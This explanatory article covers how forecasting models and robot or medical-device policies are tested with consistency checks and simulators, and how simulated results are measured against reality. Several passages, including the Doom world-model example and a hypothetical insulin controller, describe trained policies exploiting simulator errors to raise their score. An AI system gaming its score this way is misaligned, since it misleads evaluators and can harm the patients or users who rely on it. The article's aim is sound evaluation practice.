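Suppose a forecaster gives event A a probability of 0.5, event B 0.4, and "A and B" 0.7. The two events can't happen together more often than B happens, so the last figure can't be higher than 0.4. In general,

max(P(A) + P(B) − 1, 0) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

Suppose the forecaster will buy or sell tickets at its own probabilities, where each ticket pays $1 if its event happens. A trader sells it a ticket on "A and B" for 70 cents and buys one on B for 40 cents, which puts her 30 cents ahead. If both events happen, she pays out $1 and receives $1. If only B happens, she receives $1 and pays nothing. Otherwise neither ticket pays, so the forecaster loses at least 30 cents in every case.

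We can't tell from this loss which forecast is wrong. Lowering the forecast for "A and B" from 0.7 to 0.4 would remove the contradiction, but so would raising the forecasts for A and for B to 0.7. And with A at 0.5 and B at 0.4, any forecast for "A and B" between 0 and 0.4 passes the check.

A tester also needs to ignore trivial contradictions, such as a model answering 48% one time and 50% the next. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, therefore measure how large the sure profit is. They imagine a market whose prices start at the forecaster's probabilities and move as the trader bets. In the example, the trader would move all three prices to about 54% and be sure to make about 10 cents. The researchers count a violation if the profit is at least 1 cent, roughly what a forecaster loses by giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%. By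 this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini contradicted itself on 58% of the pairs of opposite questions drawn from forecasting websites.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on eight language models. They asked about events that had already happened, but after the period covered by the models' training data, so they could compare each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score. A positive correlation in the table means that less consistent forecasters were less accurate.

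| Check | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, questions from news articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Limits on "A and B" | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Limits on "A or B" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The combined figures are only a little better than those for a general-knowledge exam, whose error rates correlated with the Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38. A second way of measuring the contradictions gave correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. The researchers accept that the correlation is partly due to better models being both more consistent and more accurate. They compared few forecasters and left out any that did worse than always answering 50%.

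A system that always answers 50% is a good test of the checks themselves. It passes the check on opposites and satisfies the limits on "A and B", but it fails the check in the first row because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. That may be one reason this check was the most informative on the website questions.

For distant events, researchers can't compare the results of the checks with accuracy until the outcomes are known. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in or before 2028.

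A tester can also check how a model revises its estimates. If a model weighs evidence properly, nobody should be able to predict from its starting estimate which way the estimate will move. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) plots the change in a model's estimate against the starting estimate and uses the slope as a score. With a slope of 0.1, two estimates that start 50 points apart end 55 points apart on average. The slope was positive in 51 of 54 experiments in which models reasoned step by step. In forecasting, scores further from zero went with worse Brier scores. The paper could not show the same link for predictions of whether a conference would accept a paper, possibly because acceptance decisions are themselves unreliable. The score also cannot detect a model that ignores all evidence, because a model that never changes its estimate gets a perfect zero.

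### When a system learns to pass

Developers can make a system pass a check without making it more accurate. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on opposite questions but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on reworded ones. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a forecaster's answers to remove the sure profit a bettor could make from their inconsistencies. The forecaster became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved.

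*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) explains why correcting a contradiction can make a forecast worse. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Changing both to 45% removes the contradiction. This improves both forecasts if the true chances are 50% and 40%, but if they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and the correction makes it wrong.

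Moving a set of forecasts to the nearest consistent set can't increase their total squared error, because the real outcomes are consistent too. Moving them to a different consistent set might increase it. Yuan and colleagues compared several corrections on 1,587 questions from mid-2026, starting from the forecasts of GPT-5.1 with web search.

| Correction | Change in Brier score (negative is better) | Change in contradictions between nested events |
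| --- | --- | --- |
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask GPT-5.1 to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |
| Train a smaller model to revise forecasts, using the reasoning behind them | −9.3% | −83% |
| The same, but without rewarding consistency | −9.7% | −37% |

Rewarding consistency seems not to have improved accuracy, since the small difference between the Brier scores in the last two rows could easily be chance. Access to the reasoning mattered much more. Without it, the trained model improved the Brier score by only 2.7%.

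### False alarms and shared errors

A violation proves an error only if the relation should hold for that input. In "that guitar solo was sick", replacing "sick" with "ill" turns praise into nonsense, so a classifier that changes its answer may be right both times. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports a manual check of 937 violations, of which only about 60% were real errors. Most of the false alarms occurred because exact relations are hard to state for ordinary language, a problem that is far less common in chess and arithmetic.

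Differential testing can miss errors that the systems share, and agreement between models can overstate their accuracy for the same reason. In 1986 the software researchers John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of one program. On a million test inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Language models that learned from much of the same text may share even more errors, and a shared misconception can also pass the check on rewording.

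## Building a coarse simulator for training and testing

Consistency checks need only a system's answers, but many systems also act. An insulin pump's controller chooses a dose, which changes the patient's blood sugar and therefore the next reading the controller receives. Old records are of limited use for testing the controller because they show only what happened after the doses patients actually took. To learn what would happen after a different dose, a tester must either try it on someone or use a simulator, a model of the environment in which she can run and score the system without affecting the real world.

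### How much detail a simulator needs

Suppose the owner of an office tower wants to replace the program that decides which lift goes to which floor. A simulator for testing the new program must accurately model when people arrive, how long the doors stay open and how many people fit in a lift. It doesn't need to show what the people or the building look like. If its door times are two seconds too short, any program will look better than it is, however realistic the animation.

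The first simulator is coarse but behaviourally faithful, meaning that the system under test acts, and succeeds or fails, as it would in reality, despite the missing details. The details that can be left out depend on the system. Systems that act on images need some visual realism, but not all of it. For example, if the lift program counts waiting people with a camera, glare from the lobby floor may hide some of them, so the simulator needs to include the glare.

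Whether a simulator is accurate enough also depends on the decision. Suppose waits really average 40 seconds with the old program and 30 with the new one, and the simulator gives 50 and 38. Both figures are wrong, but they still show correctly that the new program is better. But if the owner has promised tenants an average wait under 45 seconds, the same simulator wrongly shows the old program missing that target. *The Identifiable Virtual Patient Model*, which tests a fairly simple simulator of diabetes, uses a standard of this kind. A simulated change to an insulin controller should lead to the same conclusion as a clinical study of that change.

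### A procedure for building one

The tester starts by writing down the decision. A new tenant will soon bring 30% more people into the tower, and no record covers a crowd of that size. The owner wants to know whether the new program will keep the average morning wait under 40 seconds.

She then lists the behaviours that could affect the answer. In this tower, the queue suddenly grows whenever a train arrives at the nearby station, and the lifts tend to bunch, so three arrive at once and then none for two minutes.

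Next, she includes the mechanisms that produce these behaviours. The simulated queue has to result from people arriving and lifts taking them away. If she copied the recorded queue into the simulator instead, it would match perfectly, but it would be the same whichever program controlled the lifts.

Once the detailed version is running, she simplifies one part at a time and checks whether the verdict changes. Suppose the detailed version gives an average wait of 44 seconds, so the new program fails. Giving everyone the same walking speed changes the wait to 43 seconds, which still fails, so she can keep that simplification. Replacing the bursts of people after each train with a steady stream changes it to 31, and the program would pass, so the bursts have to stay. Some parts matter only in combination, so she should also run the simulator with all the simplifications at once. She won't find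 errors that both versions contain, because she is comparing one simulator with another.

Finally, she fits the simulator to some observed patterns and checks it against others. This step comes from ecology, where researchers simulate individual animals or trees and study the population that results. Grimm, Revilla and colleagues (2005), in *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems*, described it as a general strategy for designing and testing such models. The models have many unknown parameters, and a modeller can usually find settings that reproduce any single pattern for the wrong reasons. It is much harder to match several patterns by accident. If 10% of the possible settings match each of three unrelated patterns, only one setting in a thousand matches all three. (Real patterns are usually related, so the gain is smaller.)

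The patterns also help modellers decide how much detail to include. Railsback's *Two new papers* (2005), an announcement to fellow modellers, lists making a model "complex enough but not too complex" as the first use of patterns. For example, natural beech forests in central Europe form a mosaic of patches at different stages of growth. A grid of squares that switch from one stage to the next could reproduce the mosaic, but ecologists also wanted to reproduce the layers of tall and short trees within each patch, so they had to include tree heights and competition for light. Their model could then predict things they had not used to build it, such as where the oldest trees stand, and they could check these predictions in real forests. UFZ's *The world is not enough* (2005), a press release from Grimm's research centre, suggests the same approach for traffic and financial markets.

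In the tower, the tester could fit the simulator's door times and arrivals to ordinary mornings, then check it on a week held out from the fitting, when one of the four lifts was out of service. Each remaining lift had to carry a third more people that week, which is close to the 30% that the new tenant will add.

### Equations, learned models and language models

A tester can write the simulator as equations, train a neural network to imitate the environment, or use a language model to simulate part of it. A network that predicts what happens next from the current state and an action is called a world model. Some world models produce video.

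| Kind of simulator | What it can represent | Cost | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equations and rules | Mechanisms that people understand well enough to write down | Expert work to build, usually cheap to run | A missing mechanism |
| Learned video or world model | Scenes and motions too complicated to write down | Much data and computing to train, and more for each run | Objects that vanish or move impossibly, and small errors that grow as the model's output becomes its next input |
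| Language model playing a user or a tool | Open-ended conversation and unforeseen requests | Little work to build, but a charge for every reply | Users who are too patient and clear, and tools whose replies contradict earlier ones |

Learned simulators are particularly weak where reliable data are missing, which is where this kind of testing is needed. The version of FourCastNet trained on data without strong storms could not produce them, although its weather otherwise looked normal. Simulators built from equations can be used further beyond the observed conditions, provided the same mechanisms still operate there.

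A language model playing a customer needs to behave like a real one too. If real customers hang up after a third wrong answer but the simulated one keeps rephrasing the question, a poor support program will appear to solve most problems eventually. It may matter much less that the simulated customer never makes spelling mistakes.

### Virtual patients with type 1 diabetes

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An artificial pancreas combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a controller that sets the dose. Too little insulin damages the body over years, while too much can make the patient lose consciousness within hours. Developers therefore used to test controllers on animals before people. In January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova in place of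 those animal trials. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) reports that in April the FDA allowed a human trial based on simulated tests alone.

The UVA/Padova simulator is coarse. It reduces the body to a few "compartments", each holding an amount of glucose or insulin, with equations for the flows between them. For glucose, these are

dG/dt = liver + meal − brain − urine − k₁G + k₂T

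dT/dt = k₁G − k₂T − uptake

G is the glucose in the blood, T is the glucose in muscle and fat, and k₁ and k₂ set how fast it moves between them. The liver releases less glucose when there is more glucose or insulin in the blood. The stomach is two compartments and the gut is one. Insulin acts on muscle and fat through

uptake = (a + bX) × T / (c + T)

where X measures the action of insulin after a delay, and a, b and c differ between patients. The whole model has 26 adjustable parameters. It contains no cells, and it describes a meal by its carbohydrate content alone.

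The builders took more care over the devices, modelling the delays and random errors of three commercial sensors and the way two commercial pumps release insulin in steps. A controller relies on the sensor to measure the patient's glucose, so an error in the simulated sensor can change the insulin dose even if the simulated body is perfect.

The simulator also had to represent a variety of patients. *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments* (Visentin, 2016) explains that older simulators reproduced the average patient, so testing on them showed little about whether a controller was safe for unusual patients. The 2008 version has 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Each is a set of parameter values drawn at random from a distribution estimated from real people.

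Those real people were 204 healthy volunteers without diabetes, who had eaten a meal while researchers followed glucose through their bodies with chemical tracers. The builders kept the variation between the volunteers but shifted the averages to suit diabetes, then again for adolescents and children. The tracers allowed them to fit the liver, gut and muscles separately, which matters because two errors can cancel out. A model that has the liver releasing too much glucose and the muscles absorbing too much may fit every blood glucose reading and still be wrong once a controller changes the dose. Cobelli and Dalla Man, in *Minimal and Maximal Models to Quantitate Glucose Metabolism*, give a similar reason for splitting the system at quantities that researchers can measure.

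The builders compared the simulator with data on how far a unit of insulin lowers glucose in different patients, the glucose curves of children in a trial, and episodes of moderately low glucose that researchers had induced in adults during clinical trials. Kovatchev and colleagues warned that good results in simulation do not guarantee good results in people. They saw the simulator as a way to reject bad controllers and try extreme situations before a clinical trial, which would still have to follow. This use is much easier to justify than replacing the trial.

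### Too few dangerous lows

In human trials of the controllers, patients had far more episodes of low glucose than the virtual patients had, according to *The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces*. The simulator therefore underestimated how often the most urgent danger would occur.

*The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) describes the 2013 revision. Experiments had shown that insulin acts more strongly once glucose falls below a certain level. The builders therefore multiplied bX in the uptake formula by a factor that is 1 at the patient's normal glucose level and grows as glucose falls to 60 mg/dL, below which it stays constant. They also added glucagon, a hormone that makes the liver release more glucose, and discarded randomly generated patients whose bodies behaved implausibly.

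Visentin then compared both versions with a trial in which 24 adults ate dinner and breakfast on two occasions, giving 96 glucose curves. He gave all 100 virtual adults the same meal and insulin as the real patient and picked the one whose curve best fitted the patient's.

| | Real patients | 2013 version | 2008 version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average glucose (mg/dL) | 157 | 157 | 156 |
| Episodes of low glucose (below 70 mg/dL) | 37 | 32 | 19 |
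| Share of time with low glucose | 4.0% | 6.2% | 2.5% |
| Points in the low range that match acceptably | – | 86% | 41% |

Comparing only average glucose would not have revealed any problem with the 2008 version. The 2013 version simulates low glucose much more accurately, though it now produces too much of it. For a safety test, producing too much is probably better than producing too little.

The matching procedure favoured the simulator, because it picked the best of 100 virtual patients after the real curve was known. The matches show that the virtual population contains someone like each patient, but not that anyone could have picked that virtual patient in advance. The chosen virtual patients differed from the real ones by an average of 18% in weight and 67% in the amount of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. Visentin argues that some of the difference in carbohydrate coverage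 arose because real patients were using poor doses. More seriously, no single virtual patient could match both dinner and breakfast for the same person.

One reason was that the body's response to insulin changes over the day, but the simulator kept it constant, so the same meal produced the same curve at any hour. Dalla Man and colleagues stated that the FDA had accepted both versions for a single meal only. Users could still enter a week of meals, but the results would be unrealistic.

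Visentin next fitted the model to data from 47 patients, each followed for three 23-hour stays. The fit was satisfactory only when he let both the absorption of food and the response to insulin vary between meals. He identified seven daily patterns of insulin response from a tracer study of 20 other patients and assigned one to each virtual patient. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* reports that a 2017 version includes such variation, along with the rise in glucose many patients have around dawn. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* lists tests of new insulins and glucose sensors among the later uses that the FDA has accepted.

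Exercise is still a problem because the model could not represent it. Visentin had to cut the exercise sessions out of his data for this reason, and *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* notes the same omission. A controller might pass every test in the simulator and still give a dangerous dose to someone who has just been for a run.

Low glucose has also remained hard to predict. *Validation of the UVA Simulation Replay Methodology Using Clinical Data* examines a related method from Virginia that replays a real patient's data under a different treatment. In one comparison, the simulated patients spent 84.9% of the time in the target range and the real ones 84.3%. Of five measures, only time below the range failed the equivalence test. The simulation therefore has the weakest support for low glucose, the dangerous outcome, although failing the test does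 not prove that the simulation was wrong.

### Driving simulators

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple describe GigaFlow, a driving simulator that leaves out camera images. Road users are moving shapes on a map, and the policy receives their positions and speeds directly. This takes so little computation that a single machine with eight graphics processors can simulate 42 years of driving in an hour. One policy controlled all the road users and learned by driving among copies of itself for 1.6 billion kilometres, with no recordings of human drivers.

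The researchers report that the policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in simulation and beat earlier systems on three benchmarks built by other groups, some of them with recorded traffic. The benchmark results are better evidence because the policy had not trained in those simulators, but they are still simulated. They cannot show how a car would drive if its cameras missed a cyclist, because GigaFlow does not simulate cameras.

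In February 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, announced a very different simulator, the Waymo World Model, a learned model based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It generates camera images and laser-scanner distance readings, and Waymo says it can create scenes its cars have hardly ever encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Software that acts on images has to be tested on images. But the announcement consists of examples, and a simulated elephant can look realistic without moving like a real one. Waymo would need evidence that its software brakes and steers in these scenes as it would on a real road, and it has little or no real data to compare the rarest scenes with.

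### Domain randomisation

Developers also use simulators to train a policy, because it can crash repeatedly without damaging real equipment. They rarely know the exact properties of the real environment, such as floor friction. In domain randomisation, they pick new random values for the unknown properties in each simulated run, from ranges wide enough to include the real values. The policy then has to learn behaviour that works across those ranges.

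For images, random variation can replace realism. In 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate objects using only simulated pictures with random colours, textures and lighting. The pictures did not look like a real room, but the network located real objects to within about 1.5 cm.

OpenAI applied the method to physics in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), in which a robot hand had to turn a block to one requested position after another. The researchers varied friction, weights, sizes and other properties during training in simulation. The real hand then managed a median of 13 turns in a row before failing, compared with a median of zero for a policy trained without the variation. But the variation increased the simulated practice needed to reach the same performance in simulation from 3 years to about 100.

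Randomisation can also make the final policy worse at its task. Suppose a warehouse robot moving at 2 m/s has to stop as close as possible to the edge of a loading dock. With a friction coefficient μ, it needs a braking distance of

d = v² / (2μg)

which is 34 cm on the real floor, where μ is 0.6. If its developers train it on values from 0.3 to 0.7 and it can't measure friction, it has to brake 68 cm from the edge, in case μ is 0.3. On the real floor, it stops 34 cm too early every time. A policy with some memory could recover part of this loss by braking briefly on the way and noting how quickly the robot slows.

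A range that is too narrow is worse, because on a wet floor with μ at 0.2 the robot needs 102 cm to stop and goes over the edge. Widening the range would prevent this but make the robot stop even earlier on dry floors.

Randomising a simulator's parameters also cannot add a mechanism that its equations leave out. The 300 virtual diabetes patients of 2008 differed widely in their parameters, much as the runs of a randomised simulator do. They still had too few episodes of low glucose, because their shared equations left out the stronger effect of insulin when glucose is low.

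### How a policy exploits simulator errors

Training in a simulator rewards a policy for a high score, whether the score comes from good behaviour or from an error in the simulator. For example, in *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate a level of the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They trained policies entirely inside the imitation and then tested them in the game. A setting called the temperature controlled how random the imitation was.

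| Temperature | Average score in the imitation | Average score in the game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the policy survived almost to the end in the imitation, but did no better in the game than random moves, which averaged 210. It had trained in an imitation where the monsters failed to shoot. Ha and Schmidhuber also describe policies that moved in ways that stopped fireballs from forming at all. Higher temperatures made the imitation more random, so such tricks became unreliable and the policies had to learn to dodge. Too much randomness made the imitation harder than the game, and scores fell in both. The researchers needed the real game to find that 1.15 was the best temperature, because the policy with the best score in the imitation had the worst score in the game.

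An insulin controller could exploit an error in the same way without doing anything that looks strange. For example, its training score might be the percentage of time in the target range minus three times the percentage of time with low glucose, while the simulator shows only half the lows that real patients would have.

| | In range, simulated | Low, simulated | Score | In range, real | Low, real | Score |
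| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious dosing | 75% | 1% | 72 | 74% | 2% | 68 |
| Aggressive dosing | 85% | 3% | 76 | 82% | 6% | 64 |

Training would favour aggressive dosing, which is worse for real patients. A simulator can therefore be good enough to test a controller that engineers designed by other means, but not to train one. The engineers' controller may run into the simulator's error by chance, whereas training selects for behaviour that benefits from it.

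### A different simulator for the final test

If developers test a policy in the same simulator they trained it in, any simulator error it has learned to exploit will also raise its test score. Drawing new random values doesn't solve this problem, because the equations stay the same. The final test needs a simulator that is likely to have different errors, preferably one that another team has built from different equations and data.

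Such a simulator exists for diabetes. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* (Resalat et al., 2019) started from a different set of equations, used data from 20 patients and included exercise. The metamodel study tested its dosing rule on 99 virtual patients from this simulator over two days of meals and one period of exercise. In contrast, *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, which uses reinforcement learning (training by reward), used 20 virtual patients from Simglucose, an open-source version of the UVA/Padova simulator. The FDA accepted UVA/Padova as a substitute for animal trials. The paper cites this acceptance as a reason to trust its results, but it is little evidence of whether a policy trained in such a simulator has learned to exploit the simulator's errors.

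If no second simulator exists, the developer can make one by changing the first one's mechanisms as well as its parameters. The warehouse robot could train on a floor with constant friction and take its final test on one with wet patches. She should not keep adjusting the policy until it passes, because that would make the second simulator part of the training. If the score drops sharply in the second simulator, she should watch what the policy does in the first, where it may be exploiting a flaw like the monsters that never shoot. If the score doesn't drop, the policy may still depend on an error that both simulators share, such as virtual patients who never run a fever.

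## Measuring a simulator against reality and correcting its error

A second simulator can reveal that a policy depends on errors in the first, but it can't show how far either one is from reality. To measure that, the tester needs paired runs, in which she runs the same test once in the simulator and once in reality. For example, if a robot arm has to put a cup in a box, she places a real cup 30 cm from the real gripper and a simulated cup 30 cm from the simulated one. She then gives both arms the same instruction and records whether each succeeds.

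A single pair of simulated and real runs is weak evidence of a simulator's accuracy, because a policy can fail from a starting position where it succeeded a minute earlier. Testers therefore compare success rates over many runs, or average several simulated runs from slightly different starting positions and compare the average with a real run.

### Three measures of agreement

Suppose a developer has tested three policies in both places.

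| Policy | Real success rate | Simulated success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a rising straight line. It is 1 for a perfect line and about 0.87 here. The Spearman correlation is the same calculation applied to the ranks, so it measures whether the simulator ranks the policies in the same order as reality. This simulator swaps A and B, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.5.

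Neither figure shows how much the swap would reduce real success. A developer who trusted the simulator would choose B, which succeeds 20 percentage points less often than A in reality. If A's real success rate had been 0.62, the difference would have been only 2 points, but the Spearman correlation would still be 0.5.

The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures this cost. If the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their real success rates, |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|. Otherwise it is 0. The tester takes the largest violation for each of the n policies and averages them:

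MMRV = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ violation(i, j)

In the example, the largest violation is 0.2 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C. The MMRV is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) / 3, or about 0.13. A simulator that orders every pair correctly scores 0.

All three measures miss some large errors. If the simulator had given 0.40, 0.30 and 0.15, half the real rates, both correlations would be 1 and the MMRV would be 0. Like the lift simulator with the wrong waiting times, this simulator would be good enough for choosing the better option but not for checking whether that option meets a target.

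A correlation also depends on which policies the tester compares. Suppose the simulated success rate differs from the real one by a random error of about 5 points. The Pearson correlation will be about 0.98 if the policies' real success rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, but about 0.51 if the standard deviation is only 3 points. The same simulator can therefore reliably separate good policies from very poor ones but be of little use for choosing between two good ones.

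### Navigation robots and SIMPLER

In 2020, Abhishek Kadian and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind with robots that find their way through rooms. With the simulator settings from a 2019 public competition, the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18, largely because policies had learned to slide along walls, which the simulator allowed but a real robot cannot do. After the researchers changed the settings, the correlation rose to 0.84.

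In 2024, Xuanlin Li, Kyle Hsu and colleagues did similar work for robot arms with a set of simulated environments called SIMPLER, and introduced the MMRV. They tested policies trained only on real robot data, and adjusted the simulator's movements and images to resemble the real set-up. The simulator's rankings of the policies matched the real ones.

### Google DeepMind's video simulator

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, December 2025) reports tests of a learned simulator, which, unlike a physics simulator such as SIMPLER, does not need a three-dimensional model of every object. The team started with Veo 2, a model that generates video from text, and trained it further on recordings of robots. Given an image of the scene and the robot's planned movements, the new version generates what the robot's four cameras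 would show next. The policy chooses its next movements based on those images, and the process repeats for eight seconds. People then watch the video and judge whether the attempt succeeded.

The researchers checked the simulator with more than 1,600 real trials on a two-armed robot. They first compared eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy in ordinary conditions, on five tasks such as putting a brown bar in the top pocket of a lunch bag. They made 80 combinations of scene and instruction by moving the objects and rewording the instructions, sometimes with typing errors or in another language. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, and its success rates had a strong linear relation to the real ones, though they were lower.

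For unfamiliar conditions, the team used an image editor to add something new to a picture from the robot's overhead camera. Another version of Veo filled in the other three camera views, and the policy started from these four images. For five of the eight policies, they then recreated each scene with real objects as closely as they could.

| Kind of novelty | What the researchers added | Predicted effect on the best policy |
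| --- | --- | --- |
| Small distraction | A soft toy of 8 to 10 cm | Among the two smallest |
| Large distraction | A soft toy of 25 to 30 cm | Among the two smallest |
| Background | A red, green or blue cloth | Larger |
| Object to handle | For example, a pink brush to pick up instead of a banana | Largest |

For the policy that did best in ordinary conditions, predicted and real success rates across the four kinds of novelty had a Pearson correlation of 0.86. This is encouraging, but four pairs of unrelated scores would reach 0.86 or more about 7% of the time. The MMRV was 0.06, so the predicted order was not perfect. A single swapped pair would produce that figure if its real success rates differed by about 12 percentage points.

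The team also compared the five policies with one another within each kind of novelty. The predictions followed the real results closely for backgrounds and distractions, but less closely for new objects. All five policies had low success rates with new objects, so there was little difference between them to detect. The videos still helped show why a policy failed. For example, when told to put the brush in a bowl, the best policy reached for the more familiar banana.

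Veo simulates contact poorly, especially with small objects. In one video, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. Errors like this can spoil an attempt that would have worked, which may explain part of the shortfall in predicted success.

The soft toys were new to the policies but probably not to Veo, which had learned from a very large collection of videos and images before it was trained on robot data. A simulator can be useful in conditions that the policy's training data don't cover if the simulator's own training data cover them. The study is good evidence for this, but weaker evidence that a simulator is useful in conditions new to both the policy and the simulator.

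### Simulators that err in other ways

Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, trained much smaller video models. For each real task, one person spent about six hours recording about 600 short episodes of a robot moving objects. The team then took policies from various stages of training and tested them both in the simulator and in reality, from 20 starting arrangements on each of four tasks. The simulated and real scores again correlated strongly, but on three of the four tasks the policies tended to score slightly higher in the simulator, the opposite of the result with Veo.

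A tester therefore has to measure whether a learned simulator is too hard or too easy. The 20 arrangements came from the range of conditions on which Wang and colleagues had trained the simulator, so they don't show how it would perform outside that range.

In June 2026, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* compared three physics simulators with reality on the same set of tabletop tasks. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a policy that takes images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The researchers ran five of these policies under four kinds of change and calculated how well each simulator preserved their real-world ranking.

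| | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spearman correlation, changed lighting or image quality | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Spearman correlation, changed positions | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Spearman correlation, reworded instructions | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Spearman correlation, unfamiliar objects | 0.50 | Not tested | 0.70 |
| Average MMRV | 0.060 | 0.128 | 0.030 |

REALM was the best of the three on average, but not for every kind of change. VLA-Arena ranked the five policies correctly when the instructions changed, but did no better than chance when the images changed. SIMPLER did worst on average, although its rankings had matched reality in 2024 with other tasks and policies.

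These differences are uncertain. A random ordering of five policies has a Spearman correlation of 0.7 or more with the real ordering about 12% of the time, and each real success rate comes from at most 45 runs. The researchers warn against reading the results as a definitive ranking of the simulators.

They also checked whether each simulator revealed the same weaknesses in the policies as real tests did. In the real tests, unfamiliar objects harmed the policies most, followed by changed positions. REALM reproduced this order, but in VLA-Arena changed positions did by far the most harm. A developer who relied on VLA-Arena would have collected training data with more varied positions instead of the more varied objects she needed.

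A policy can fail in a simulator because the images look different from those it trained on. To reduce this problem, the researchers trained the policies briefly on demonstrations recorded in REALM. With ten demonstrations per task, the average Spearman correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.88 and the MMRV halved. With 20, REALM showed which changes did the most harm less accurately than it had with no extra training. The researchers suspect that the policies had begun to memorise fixed movements. They needed the real results to see that ten was better than 20, just as Ha and Schmidhuber needed the real game to find the best temperature for their imitation of Doom.

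*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports closer agreement without this extra step, using a physics simulation built from a single video of the scene. Over seven tasks, the mean Pearson correlation was 0.91 and the mean MMRV was 0.018. The paper reports a correlation more than 0.59 lower for a rival system, PolaRiS, but PolaRiS works better when the policies are first trained briefly in it, and the comparison left out that step. The tasks also suited the measurement, because the researchers gave easier ones to the policies they had not trained further, so that the success rates would not all be zero. On the three harder tasks, they compared only three policies.

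### Correcting the average error

A correct ranking doesn't tell the developer how often a policy will succeed. But if she has paired runs, she can estimate the simulator's average error and remove it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, present a method for this called SureSim. It applies prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023 as a way to combine a few reliable measurements with many predictions from a model. Astronomers, for example, can combine a few galaxies that people have classified with many that a program has. The estimate is

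average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs

Suppose the developer tests a policy on 40 scenes, both in reality and in the simulator. It succeeds on 60% of them in reality and 70% in the simulator, so the average paired difference (real minus simulated) is −0.10. She then simulates thousands more scenes, and the average score is 0.74. Her estimate of the real success rate is 0.74 − 0.10, or 0.64.

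This is higher than the 60% she observed because the 40 paired scenes seem to have been slightly harder than average. The simulated success rate was 0.70 on those scenes and 0.74 overall, and the method corrects for this chance difference.

The simulator can be useful even if its average error is large. If its scores were always 0.30 too high, the paired difference would be −0.30 in every scene, and correcting by that amount would remove the error completely. The method works less well when the difference varies from scene to scene.

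### When simulated runs add information

With 40 real trials and no simulator, the standard error of a 60% success rate is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 40), or 7.7 points. If the developer can run as many simulations as she likes, the remaining uncertainty in the corrected estimate comes from the 40 paired differences. The simulator therefore helps only if those differences vary less than the real outcomes do:

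Var(Y − S) < Var(Y)

where Y is the real outcome of a scene and S the simulated one. Expanding the left side gives

ρ > σ_S / (2σ_Y)

where ρ is the correlation between the paired outcomes and σ_S and σ_Y are their standard deviations. For success rates of 0.7 and 0.6, these are 0.46 and 0.49, so the correlation must exceed about 0.47. The number of real trials doesn't affect this threshold, because it divides both variances.

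The next table applies this to the 40 pairs in the example. Its last column gives the number of real trials needed to get the same precision without a simulator.

| Scenes where the two outcomes differ | Correlation | Standard error of the corrected estimate | Equivalent number of real trials |
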